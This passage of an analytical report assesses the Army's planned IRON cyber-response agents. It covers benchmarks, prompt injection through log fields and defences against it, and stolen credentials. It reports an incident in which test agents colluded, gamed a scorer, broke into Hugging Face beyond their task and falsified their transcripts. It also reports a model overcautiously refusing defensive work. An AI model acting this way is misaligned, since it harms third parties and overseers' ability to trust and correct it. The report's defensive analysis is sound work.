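To respond properly to an alert, IRON would have to work out what else the attacker did. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tested this skill using 57 tables of logs from a fictional company and eight attacks on it, each re-creating a real attack. Each question gives the agent an alert and a few details, and the agent must search the tables for something further along the attack, such as an account or a network address. A correct answer scores 1 point, and a wrong answer earns part of a point if it includes a correct intermediate finding.

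The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 0.606 on 589 questions, about twice the 0.293 that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, averaged. The published scores only cover models up to late 2025, so current models probably do better. But every question concerns a real attack, so the test doesn't measure whether an agent can tell if an attack happened, which is half of IRON's job.

*CyberSOCEval* (2025) is even further from IRON's work because the model neither searches a network for evidence nor carries out a response. Instead, it answers multiple-choice questions about reports on how malicious software behaved in a test environment and intelligence reports on attackers. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) explains that under the stricter of the two measures, a model must pick all the correct options and no others, which makes this a demanding test of reading.

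*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) used more varied evidence, including network traffic, computer memory and phishing emails. The researchers, from Concordia University and Canada's defence research agency, tested 11 models on 25 incidents and a separate set of 135 alerts, some of them false. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did much better than earlier models, especially on the harder tasks, but still made many mistakes.

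The Canadian incidents came from training websites, and the models might have seen published solutions to them during their own training. The researchers therefore reworded the descriptions, renamed the files and ran an extra check on newer exercises. Another exercise showed why such precautions are necessary. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) could verify only 14 of the 19 targets that a team of AI attackers had captured, because the agents had looked up published solutions, which would not exist for a live Army network.

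A test from July 2026 included newer models. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) broke into ten cloud servers and gave 23 models a copy of each disk, along with the alerts and scan results from a security product. Only 30–40% of the attackers' actions could trigger alerts, so a model had to find the rest on the disk. It then wrote a report describing the intrusion and a plan for cleaning the server. Three AI models graded the reports against 280 checkpoints that security experts designed.

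| Model | Score for finding problems | Score for planning the clean-up |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.0% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 78.0% | 54.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.8% | 31.5% |

The agents found much more than conventional scanning did. The gap was clearest for persistence mechanisms, the changes an attacker makes to keep access after a restart or clean-up. Scanning scored 2.1% on finding them, while Opus 4.7 scored 67.8% and Qwen3.7 Max scored 79.0%. This is good evidence that an agent with access to raw data can find things the alerts miss.

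The clean-up plans were weaker, mostly because they were incomplete. A model typically stopped a malicious program and deleted its file, but failed to change the leaked passwords or check that the server still worked. No model found and fixed everything on any of the ten servers.

Opus 4.7 also refused every attempt at the case involving a self-spreading malicious software package, citing safety grounds, so its average covers only nine servers. A similar refusal during a real attack would leave that attack uninvestigated. The vendors need to know how often their chosen model refuses defensive work, particularly when the evidence contains attack code.

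Two features of the test make the models look better than they are. Every server had been compromised, so models were rarely penalized for being too quick to report an attack. The judges also graded the written plans without running them, and a command that looks correct may still fail on an old server with an unusual configuration.

### Telling attacks from false alarms

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing IRON's first task. The researchers replayed four days of recorded logs through a working SIEM and took 1,247 of the resulting alerts, of which 225 came from an attack. An agent received one alert at a time, searched the logs, and either dismissed the alert or passed it to an analyst.

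The researchers first tried five common agent designs, all running on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. These missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts. The simplest design, which made up to three searches and then decided, was the most accurate and the cheapest, at 1.6 cents per alert.

Many of the misses happened because the agent's searches returned no records. One design, which chose each search based on the last result, dismissed 30% of the real attacks when at least one search returned records and 99% when none did. It treated the lack of records as evidence that no attack had happened. This would be a serious fault on the Army's network, where some logs are incomplete.

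Asking an agent to review its own verdict made its decisions less accurate overall. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 correct ones. In another, it corrected 25 wrong decisions but reversed 132 correct ones.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA, which divides the work among several agents. One agent gathers evidence and commits to a verdict. Another, which cannot see the first one's reasoning, looks for contradictions and gaps. A judge then decides, and it needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts and wrongly flagged 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents.

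A single agent may be able to achieve most of that improvement. In a smaller trial with 54 attack alerts, the evidence-gathering agent alone caught 50 attacks and raised five false alarms. The full system also caught 50 and raised only one false alarm, but it used more than five times as many tokens. The overall difference was too small to be statistically significant. Given the Army's worries about token cost, it would make sense to save the full team for alerts where a mistake would be serious.

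The attack alerts in the main test were also unusually easy to separate from the rest. Two detection rules for failed web requests produced 220 of them and no harmless alerts in the sample. A filter that flagged every alert from those two rules would therefore have caught slightly more attack alerts than AIDA, which caught 218, with no false alarms. The agents had no way of knowing this, so their score does reflect an ability to recognise attacks, but mostly noisy scans of a website. AIDA missed four of the five alerts from the two rarer kinds of attack activity.

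On a second set of recordings with different attacks, it caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and wrongly flagged only two of 317 harmless ones. It missed the other attack alert because a search returned only the original alert, and all three reasoning agents accepted that as enough evidence.

Attacks made up 18% of the alerts in the main test and 6% in the second, far more than on a live network. In the main test, AIDA wrongly flagged about 1.2% of harmless alerts. If only one alert in 10,000 were a real attack, as in the earlier base-rate calculation, more than 99% of the alerts AIDA flagged would be false alarms. That many false alarms might be tolerable if IRON only passed the flagged alerts to analysts, but not if it isolated a computer each time.

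### Containing an attack without stopping work

Choosing a response is harder to test, because the response changes the network and the attacker can react. Most researchers test this in simulations. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) reports that in one simulation, an earlier version of CAGE Challenge 4, a language-model agent matched the strongest entry trained by trial and error. But simulations are much simpler than real networks. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (2026), Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues call this gap the most pressing limitation of defensive agents. They point out that agents in simulations often see the network's full state, while real defenders have partial and delayed information. The researchers work at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, but the paper gives their own views.

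In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) tested agents in conditions closer to those of a real network. They trained the agents by reinforcement learning in a simulation, then moved them to a network of 37 virtual machines on the Swedish Defence Research Agency's cyber range, a facility for realistic exercises. An automated attacker worked for two hours while simulated staff sent emails and opened files. The defending agent could switch a machine off or block its traffic to other parts of the network.

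Each run had two costs, one for the machines the attacker controlled and one for the disruption the defender caused. The researchers compared two trained agents with a fixed rule that reacted to every alert, with doing nothing, and with five people experienced in reading logs. These are the average costs with simulated staff present, where lower is better:

| Defender | Wide-ranging attacker, total cost | Focused attacker, total cost | Focused attacker, harm from the attack | Focused attacker, disruption from the defence |
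|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No action | 10,875 | 2,883 | 2,883 | 0 |
| Fixed rule | 12,157 | 9,525 | 1,479 | 8,046 |
| Trained agent | 14,270 | 13,205 | 1,435 | 11,770 |
| Agent trained with false alarms | 8,597 | 5,812 | 1,655 | 4,157 |
| People | 2,875 | 2,956 | 2,141 | 815 |

Against the focused attacker, every automated defender did worse than no defender. They all limited the attacker more than the human defenders did, but even the best of them caused five times as much disruption. The harm from the attack would have to count more than three times as heavily before that agent did better than no defender. The agents did poorly largely because they acted on false alerts set off by ordinary staff activity.

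Adding errors to the training helped a great deal. The better agent trained with a 1% rate of false alarms and missed events, and it learned to wait more often. The vendors could apply the same idea by testing IRON on long stretches of ordinary traffic with few or no attacks. The trained agents could also handle the removal of some machines from the network. That is encouraging for an Army network that keeps changing, but removing familiar machines is a much easier test than adding unfamiliar ones.

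The human result comes from only five people, three of whom faced the focused attacker and two the other. The agents were not language models and had only two actions, both drastic. IRON could use a brief firewall block and read a service ticket before acting, so it should be able to do better. Nyberg and colleagues also compared people with agents. Comparing analysts with and without AI help would be more useful for a pilot in which people stay closely involved.

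One way to avoid harmful responses is to test them first on a copy of the network. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (Gao, Chen and Li, 2026) describes a system of agents that use such a working copy, called a digital twin. One agent guesses what the attacker did and replays it in the copy. If the effects differ from those on the real network, the agent revises its guess. Other agents then plan the recovery and try out the commands in the copy. In tests of three attacks on a network of 33 components, the system's recovery success rate was 18 to 31 percentage points higher than those of systems built on leading commercial models, although its models were small enough to run locally.

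The Army would struggle to copy its whole network in this way because it does not have uniform data on what is connected to it. Copying one well-documented site is more realistic. Rehearsal also takes time, so it suits patches better than urgent isolation.

### When the attacker is an AI agent too

An automated attacker with a fixed set of techniques is easier to beat than one that changes its plan. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues therefore had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 attack and defend the same networks. The defender had administrators' passwords and a map of the network. It also had a 30-minute head start on the last two networks in the table, which were built for professional exercises.

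| Network | Attacker's result without a defender | Attacker's result with a defender |
|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 targets | None |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 targets | None |
| Company network | 11 machines in about 4 hours | 6 machines in about 12 hours |
| Two linked organisations | 16 machines in about 48 hours | None in about 7 hours |

For the first two networks, the table shows the defender's best strategy, in which one agent controlled every machine. When a single agent guarded just one of the 30 machines on the second network, the attacker still captured at least 18 targets.

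Some of these impressive results overstate the defender's success. On the 30-machine network, the defender blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable. This counted as a complete win because the score covered only what the attacker captured, but it would have scored very badly on Nyberg and colleagues' measure.

On the network of two linked organisations, the attacker had much less time when it faced a defender. Without one, it took only three machines in a session of about four hours, and three again in a session of about ten. The fairer comparison is therefore three machines without a defender and none with one. A smaller model also kept the attacker out of this network, even though many of its defences covered the wrong part of it. Strong passwords and other existing protections were mainly what stopped the attacker.

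One run on the company network shows how an adaptive opponent can exploit a single oversight. The defender changed the passwords of every account in the company's central directory but left the factory password on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in to that system and read the new passwords from the defender's commands in the logs. In another run, the smaller model disabled password logins on its own machine without setting up another way in, and locked itself out for the rest of the exercise.

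On the last two networks, each defending model had only one run. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also include employees of the companies that sell the agent software and the exercise platform. IRON would start in a worse position than these defenders, because it would be responding to an alert and the attacker might already be inside the network.

### What the Army has learned from its own agents

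Panoptic Junction is the only one of the Army's AI defence tools with a published success rate. It analyses how a system is built and uses threat intelligence to select which weaknesses to monitor. FedTech's *TechNet Augusta* (2025) reported in August that the prototype had detected malicious activity with 87% success and that ARCYBER was expanding it into a 12-month pilot.

The article does not explain what the 87% measures. If it is the share of attacks detected, the prototype missed 13%, and its false alarm rate is unknown. If it is the share of all verdicts that were correct, 87% could be poor, because where only one alert in 10,000 is real, a system that ignored every alert would be right 99.99% of the time. The number of attacks tested also matters, because 87% of 15 attacks is much weaker evidence than 87% of 1,500.

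The pilot should have finished around August 2026 if it began on time. The prototype's 87% still appears to be the only public measurement, which is little evidence for letting the tool act on threats, as the Army now wants.

Task Force Lexington has moved faster. ARCYBER set it up in April 2026 with eight to ten people, and in about 45 days the task force built and trained agents that copy human workflows, DefenseScoop reported. The agents' roles include data engineer, host analyst and exploitation analyst. By August, ARCYBER had 17 "agentic mission elements and cyber protection mission elements" searching the network every day. A mission element is usually a team, so this may not mean 17 individual agents.

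According to Eubank, the agents train to the same standard as people. They start in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, where people check their work and retrain them after mistakes before gradually letting them work on the Army's network. This order is sensible, and it gives the agents experience with real equipment that no public test can offer. But a standard designed for people may not reveal an agent's weaknesses. The agents in Tsegai and colleagues' test often failed to notice missing logs, which a human analyst who passes the course would probably catch.

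In October, Eubank said that none of the agents "have strayed", Lawrence reported. This is reassuring about their obedience but doesn't measure how well they find intruders, since an agent could dismiss every alert without straying. ARCYBER could publish the share of planted attacks that the agents detect, or how often analysts overturn the agents' findings, without revealing much about its network.

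The task force has avoided commercial frontier models, the most capable ones from the large AI companies. Eubank gave the cost of tokens and the lack of AI governance as reasons. The research partly supports him. AIDA did as well with Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that anyone can download, as with GPT-4.1. But size and price don't reliably predict performance. Llama 3.1 8B is nearly as large as Qwen3.5 9B but caught only 5 of 54 attacks. Several of the best downloadable models, including Qwen, are Chinese, which may rule them out for the Army.

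Small models look less safe for complicated responses. On the company network, the smaller defender detected the attacker about ten times faster than Opus 4.6 did, but the network lost as many machines as it did with no defender. A small model for sorting alerts and a stronger one for difficult cases might suit IRON better than one model for both. It is not known whether Project Griffin's vendors will follow Lexington's policy.

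### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

Pugh told Breaking Defense that opinions differ, but that he thinks AI "has to be more advantageous for defenders." That sounds more like a goal than a finding, although there is a reasonable case for it.

Defenders know their own network and can change it before an attack. On the undefended company network, the AI attacker relied on default passwords, reused passwords and ordinary administrative tools, and exploited no software flaws. A defending agent that found and fixed those weaknesses would shut out both human and AI attackers, and it could do so at a quiet time with people checking its work. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also cite an earlier trial that found no statistically significant difference between AI attackers and defenders in live hacking contests.

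But much of this advantage lies outside IRON's job. The Army has asked for a system that, apart from patching, responds to alerts, and a defender who waits for an alert loses the chance to prepare. The hacking contests were also much simpler than an Army network, and a trial that finds no significant difference does not prove the two sides are equal.

One argument that AI agents favour attackers is that attackers can use them more easily. Dotterrer and colleagues write that one person can launch an attacking agent with little equipment, while a defending organisation must connect its agent to many systems, test it and coordinate its use. Attackers can also tolerate more mistakes. In September 2025 someone used Claude to attack several networks at once with little human direction. The model made errors of reasoning and method, but the attack still broke into more than one network. A defending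 agent with a similar error rate would cut off its own side's computers.

Attacking agents are also improving quickly. In November 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months, and the next models exceeded that faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed one of the institute's two simulated attacks in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

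Even recent judgements about agents' abilities go out of date quickly. Dotterrer and colleagues doubted that agents could sustain a long attack, partly because GPT-5.2 Codex had scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a test of complete multi-stage attacks. By June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 had reached 36.7%, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko.

Better models help both sides, so the advantage probably goes to whoever can start using them sooner. For now that is the attacker, at least against an organisation like the Army. A criminal can switch to a new model on the day it comes out, while the Army took six months to go from its April exercise to choosing two vendors. IRON could narrow that gap only if the Army can check and install new models quickly.

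## Could the agents themselves endanger the network?

Wayne Sok, the Army's product manager for defensive cyber warfare, thinks the agents could endanger the network. In August he asked firms to help the Army use agents securely, "so that it doesn't inadvertently increase our attack surface", DefenseScoop reported. An attack surface is everything an attacker could try to break into or manipulate. IRON would enlarge it, because its agents would read text that attackers can write and could disconnect the Army's computers. An attacker might deceive an agent with that text, steal its powers, or provoke it into using them. Even without an attacker, an agent might go beyond its task.

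### Instructions hidden in logs

An AI agent that reads security logs may take text planted by an attacker as an instruction, a problem known as prompt injection. When someone probes a website, the server records the address they requested, the name their browser gave and any username they tried. The visitor chooses all three, so an attacker can put a sentence in one of these fields and the defender's own software will store it.

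Language models are prone to this because they receive instructions and evidence in a single stream of text. Dotterrer and colleagues write that a model has no principled way to tell commands it should carry out from text it should only process. In the clerk's case, the attacker might plant a line saying that an administrator had approved the three logins. An agent that relied on that line would dismiss the alert and leave LT-2209 connected.

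In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how often such text works by adding it to artificial log entries that recorded attacks. They then had GPT-4o-mini classify the entries, summarise them or recommend a response. Orders to ignore earlier instructions never got an attack classified as harmless, but false claims of authority succeeded 68% of the time when the model had no defences. Summaries were even easier to corrupt. Text that imitated the log's formatting succeeded in 96% of cases, usually because the model left out the attack or played it down. This is a problem even if a person approves every action, since an analyst who reads only the agent's summary would be deceived too.

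Simple defences helped, but not enough. Labelling the log fields as untrusted data cut the average success rate across all attacks and tasks from 26.6% to 17.3%. Labelling the fields and filtering out suspicious phrases cut it to 13.2%, while labelling them and restricting the model to fixed answers cut it to 11.8%. These averages include two kinds of attack that rarely worked, so an attacker who avoided those would succeed more often. Restricting the answers also made false claims of authority more effective. They got 15% of attacks classified as harmless when the fields were only labelled, and 33% when the answers were restricted too.

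That model could only give opinions, but *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that choose an action, using three small models and simulated tools. Each agent had a network problem to solve and a text to read, such as a log, alert or ticket. In 80 scenarios, the text included a malicious instruction or a false claim, such as an invented approval. Testing all three models on these scenarios gave 240 trials. An action counted as unsafe if the agent changed a configuration without real approval or looked up sensitive details of the network's layout.

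| Defence | Attacks that led to an unsafe action | Legitimate changes carried out |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 82.5% | 100% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 25.6% | 100% |
| Markers around the untrusted text | 18.3% | Not tested |
| Second check by the same model | 10.0% | Not tested |
| Ban on all configuration changes | 5.0% | 0% |
| Policy gate | 0% | 100% |

The policy gate is ordinary code that checks each proposed action before it runs. It allows a configuration change only if a separate approval record names the same tool, device and change, and the approved time window is open. An attacker cannot alter that record by writing text in a log. The perfect score is partly a result of the test's design, because none of the attacks had a valid approval record and Shayoni and colleagues assumed that attackers could not forge one. The result is still a strong argument against letting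 the model authorize its own actions.

IRON's policy check could work as such a gate, but its job would be harder because nobody files an approval for isolating a laptop before an attack happens. The gate could confirm from the equipment list that LT-2209 is an office laptop, but it would have to rely on the model's interpretation of the logs to determine whether the attack is real. A gate also cannot stop an agent from wrongly doing nothing, which is probably the failure an intruder would want most. *NetInjectBench* did not test that failure because it had no tool for closing an alert.

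Another defence is to clean the records before the agent reads them. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* studies agents that run IT systems and presents an automated attack that needs no prior knowledge of its target. According to a summary in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), planted records led agents to compromise the servers they managed. Cleaning the records blocked these attacks without harming the agents' normal performance. This worked partly because text written by users matters little when an agent is fixing a fault. In security, however, that text is often the evidence, and deleting the strange web address an intruder requested might remove the only sign of the intrusion.

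More advanced models are vulnerable too. In a public competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to inject instructions into agents running on 13 leading models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). A model's capability was a poor predictor of its resistance, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was highly capable but the most vulnerable. The scenarios involved everyday software tools, coding and web pages rather than network defence, and newer models may perform differently. But even a 0.5% success rate is a serious weakness if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, 139 attempts would give the attacker slightly more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker could write 139 log entries in seconds but,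 unlike the contestants, would not see the agent's replies.

The Army's own plans could add to the hostile text. Another ARDS project uses AI agents for deception, which may involve decoys (fake systems meant to attract intruders). *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) warns that if a decoy accepts files or messages, attackers can write whatever they like there, knowing that a defender will read it. If those decoys sent alerts to IRON, its agents would need to treat the contents with particular suspicion.

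None of IRON's published requirements mentions prompt injection. The closest is a requirement, in the notice reprinted by Intelligence Community News, that IRON tell genuine threats from false positives. Confidence thresholds offer little protection, because planted text can change the score. Zero trust helps to keep out impostor devices, but it doesn't stop a genuine sensor from passing on text an attacker wrote. The audit trail may have no record of a successful deception if IRON has to open tickets only for actions and not for alerts it dismisses.

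The Army has a tool called ARGUS that runs more than 1,000 tests on AI models for prompt injection and other faults, according to Hochenberg (2026) in *CECOM ASIC hosts Summer 2026 System Security Engineering Forum*. ARGUS can also block malicious prompts while a model is in use. The article gives no success rates and does not connect ARGUS with Project Griffin.

### Stolen credentials and provoked responses

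IRON needs credentials, such as passwords or digital keys, before Defender or a firewall will accept its commands. Anyone who stole them could isolate computers or open a firewall without deceiving an AI model. The defending agent that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested could change firewall rules and passwords, stop programs and isolate computers. Those powers made it effective, but an attacker who took it over would have controlled almost everything it was protecting. In one run the attacker gained some of that control by reading new passwords from the defender's logged commands.

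The connections between agents and tools need protecting too. World Wide Technology's prototype uses MCP for these connections. Dotterrer and colleagues warn that an attacker who controls an MCP server can alter the data an agent receives and the commands it sends.

An attacker might not need the credentials if they can provoke IRON into using them. Many computer systems lock an account after several wrong passwords, so anyone can lock out a colleague by repeatedly typing the wrong one. IRON could have the same weakness on a larger scale. If an intruder made a supply server look like the source of an attack, IRON might cut the server off.

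*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models an attacker who hides, adds, replays or distorts records on computers they already control. The proposed defence limits the sequence of steps an agent may take and has two decision-making policies check each other. It also assumes that at least one source of records stays trustworthy. This assumption is reasonable where an endpoint sensor, a firewall and a login server all record the same event, but less reasonable in the parts of the Army's network that lack sensors.

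A badly designed response can also leave the defender unable to see part of the network. When the agents that Nyberg and colleagues tested blocked a machine's traffic, they also blocked alerts from its sensor, so they could no longer see what was happening there. Isolating a machine through Defender keeps Defender's own connection open, so its data still gets through. A firewall block might cut off sensors unless IRON first checks which ones depend on the connection.

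Three ordinary security measures would limit the damage from a stolen, deceived or provoked agent. The Army has not said whether IRON will use them in this form.

**Narrow permissions** give each agent only the access its job requires. An agent that searches logs about LT-2209 does not need permission to isolate it. A separate program could hold Defender's `Machine.Isolate` permission and accept requests only for office laptops. If planted text deceived the log-reading agent, the agent could still ask the program to isolate a healthy laptop, but it could not shut down a command server or open a firewall.

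**Separate identities** give each agent its own account, ideally with credentials that expire within minutes or hours. Administrators can then see in Defender's records which agent sent a command, and can cut off a compromised agent without stopping the others. They could do neither if the agents shared an account.

**Rate limits** cap how many actions an agent may take in a given time. If an attacker provokes IRON into isolating one computer every second, the Army loses 3,600 computers in an hour. With a limit of five every ten minutes, it loses 30. The limit also slows the response to a real outbreak, since isolating 200 infected laptops at that rate would take more than six hours. An attacker could also use up the allowance with false incidents before starting the real attack. IRON should therefore alert a person when it reaches its limit, who can raise the limit or stop the agent.

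Some evidence suggests that agents can still do useful work under tight controls. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a cloud engineering system that combined identity checks, limited permissions and isolation. Every run ended in either a verified deployment or a logged failure after a limited number of retries. That is a good result for orderly behaviour, but it doesn't measure how well the system resists attack.

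Some of IRON's requirements address these risks. Its commands go through existing PEPs and cover only seven functions, which limits what a deceived agent can do. Under zero trust, each agent should have to prove its identity and receive as little access as possible, although the Army has not explained how it will apply zero trust to agents. If an attacker provoked a wave of isolations, the undo function could reverse them, and the kill switch could stop those still pending at higher tiers. The public requirements do not include a rate limit.

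Stolen credentials are harder to deal with, because a thief could send commands to Defender without going through IRON. The confidence thresholds, service tickets and kill switch would not stop those commands. Administrators would have to notice them in Defender's records and cancel the credentials there.

### Agents that exceed their task

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days.

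OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through a particular flaw. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all installed software from the same internal store, and some discovered that they could leave messages for each other there. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 later joined the attack.

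The agents were mainly trying to cheat. Many of those with impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the automated scorer, and they hoped data on Hugging Face would reveal how it worked. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. By the next afternoon the agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. Their written reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined in to help the other agents. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

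Sok called the incident a "reality check" and stressed that the harm was unintended. He asked his audience to consider the effects adversaries would cause on purpose. If agents can break into another company while trying to pass a test, an attacker who steers such agents could do worse.

IRON will sometimes face impossible tasks as well. For example, an agent might have to isolate a computer that no PEP can reach. A persistent agent could then try another method, such as using credentials it found in a log. The vendors can reduce this risk by letting agents report failure and hand the case to a person without penalty. Keeping the agents separate would be difficult because they need to share findings and may all read and write the same tickets.

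The incident also casts doubt on audit trails that agents write themselves. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents had falsified part of the record, so the transcript showed one command when another had run. The cases METR found were small tests, but its investigators relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts and could have missed subtler cases. For IRON, the safer record of an isolation is the one Defender makes when it receives the command. Software could compare that record with the service ticket and warn a person if they differ.

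By contrast, Eubank said in October that none of ARCYBER's agents had strayed, and he credited a "tight framework", Lawrence reported. Eubank compared the agents to inexperienced human operators who are "only allowed to do so much".

ARCYBER's agents differ from OpenAI's in scale and freedom. ARCYBER had 17 mission elements searching its network in August, while about 1,200 agents used OpenAI's message board. ARCYBER's agents have narrow roles, and people check their work. OpenAI's agents were told to break into software, and OpenAI described the main model involved as highly persistent. Task Force Lexington has also avoided the most capable commercial models, which may make its agents less able to find a way around their limits.

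A clean record is also weak evidence if it covers few tasks. Suppose ARCYBER's agents had completed 1,000 independent tasks without straying. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000. At 10,000 investigations a day, IRON could then have up to 30 such incidents daily. ARCYBER has not published how many tasks its agents have completed or explained how it would detect one that strayed. Eubank also plans to loosen the guardrails over time, and the agents' behaviour under tight rules is weaker evidence of how they would behave after that.

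The kill switch, the audit trail and the use of PEPs are the published requirements that address this danger most directly. They work well as long as an agent acts within the system that enforces them. If an agent found another way to act, it would leave no ticket, and administrators would have no pending command to cancel. To stop it, they would need to shut down the agent itself, revoke its credentials and block its access to other networks, and none of the published requirements covers those steps.

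## How will the Army judge the pilot?

The Army has chosen two vendors and still has to decide whether what they build works well enough to use. The rules for choosing vendors are partly public. The Army has published no pass marks, test sites or end date for the test of the finished prototype, and Harper's report on the awards in late October gives none. But officials have said a good deal about what they want from IRON, and the Army could measure most of it.

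### How the Army chose two vendors

The IRON notice is a call for solutions under the Army Open Solicitation. According to a U.S. Army article, firms can use the solicitation to propose ideas at any time in broad areas where the Army lacks a capability, or to answer a call about a defined problem. Each call has its own deadline and evaluation criteria, and the criteria for Project Griffin are not generally available.

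The three phases that DefenseScoop reported probably followed the usual sequence, which the procurement-tracking site Sweetspot summarizes from official documents in *Army Open Solicitation (AOS)*. A firm first submits a solution brief covering the technology, the company's viability, a rough price and a schedule. On the open-ended route, the brief can be at most five pages or fifteen slides. Promising firms may then give a live pitch. The last phase is a full proposal with the detail needed to negotiate an agreement.

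On the open-ended route, the Army judges briefs on technical merit, schedule, affordability and the company's viability. It probably used similar criteria for Project Griffin, though it may have weighted them differently.

The Army could limit the pitches to seven firms but did not have to, so the limit is consistent with the ten finalists Lawrence reported. The Army may have heard all ten, or it may have picked ten good briefs and invited some of those firms to pitch.

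Another call from the same summer shows how detailed the criteria can be, though it concerns the control systems that run power, water and buildings on Army bases, not Project Griffin. Army Contracting Command's *Enterprise-wide OT/ICS/FRCS Modernization and Integration Prototype 1.0*, also called ICED-603, begins with pass-or-fail requirements. The Army rejects a firm if its brief breaks the format rules, if it cannot prove that it protects sensitive information, or if its product contains components from prohibited foreign sources. A similar sourcing rule could exclude Chinese AI models from Project Griffin.

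Evaluators then score the remaining firms from 0 to 10 on four factors:

| Factor in ICED-603 | Weight |
|---|---:|
| Whether the repairs work and leave the system secure | 45% |
| Compatibility with existing and older equipment | 30% |
| Reliable and permitted supply of components | 15% |
| Handling of differences between the plans and the real site | 10% |

A weighted total can hide a serious weakness. A firm that scored 3 ("marginal") on the first factor and 10 on the others would still get 6.85 overall, which counts as "acceptable". For IRON, the Army would do better to use pass/fail tests for the most dangerous faults, so that a low token bill can't make up for cutting off the wrong command server.

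Finalists for ICED-603 had to write repair plans for two sample sites instead of working on a live network. The Army has not said whether Project Griffin's finalists had to run their software against attacks. The Army can use briefs and pitches to judge who understands the problem and has a plausible product, but it can learn little from them about how often an agent would isolate a healthy computer.

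The contract could take either of two forms. Nesaw (2025), in *CPE-IEW&S Kicks Off First CSO Solicitation Focused on Electromagnetic Warfare*, explains that such calls from the executive office behind Project Griffin end in either an Other Transaction Agreement, which is exempt from the ordinary federal procurement rules, or a contract under Part 12 of those rules, which covers commercial products and services. The Army has not said which it used here. World Wide Technology calls its work a prototype, which suggests but does not confirm an Other Transaction Agreement.

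### What is public about the test

The Army and the vendors may already have agreed on pass marks in private. According to Nesaw, the Army and the chosen firm work out the scope, timelines and deliverables after the selection. ICED-603 places the performance metrics and acceptance criteria in the prototype agreement. If Project Griffin follows this pattern, its pass marks are in agreements the Army has not released.

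Involving the vendors makes sense because they know what their software can do. Kim Nugent, who heads contract planning at the executive office, told Nesaw that the office was "letting industry tell us what they think right looks like". That is a good way to find designs the Army had not thought of, but it is a poor way to set a pass mark, because vendors have a reason to prefer measures on which their software does well.

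The Army's public plans for testing date from the April exercise, when it announced that it would pilot promising tools within 30 to 90 days and field them to operational units soon afterwards. Axios reported that ARCYBER would use its internal testing laboratory for these pilots, before formal procurement. The plan predates Project Griffin, so it may not apply. If it does, and the cycle began with the project's announcement in the week of 26 October, the cycle would end between late November and late January. Pugh's more recent phrase, "rapid sprints", suggests short cycles but doesn't specify their length.

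Other calls have allowed longer. One for software to manage soldiers' training asked for a working prototype within six months, according to Sweetspot's summary. On that schedule, IRON would be ready for a final evaluation around the end of April 2027.

Pugh's monthly meetings track progress but don't test the agents. A team could report good progress every month and still deliver an agent that dismisses real attacks.

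ICED-603 also describes iterative prototyping, in which officials review the work after each phase and the vendor uses their comments in the next. This clause refers to the shared open solicitation, so it probably covers Project Griffin too. Iterative prototyping would let the Army correct a bad design early, but the software would keep changing during testing, which makes it harder to collect enough evidence about any one version.

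The Army may get help with its evaluation methods from a separate call about AI assurance and the validation of autonomous systems. HigherGov's *Army Open Solicitation (AOS)*, a record of changes to the solicitation, lists the call, but no public source links it to Project Griffin.

### From demands to measurements

The measures in this table are inferences from the Army's published demands. None of them comes from the Army.

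| What the Army wants | Possible measure | How the result could mislead |
|---|---|---|
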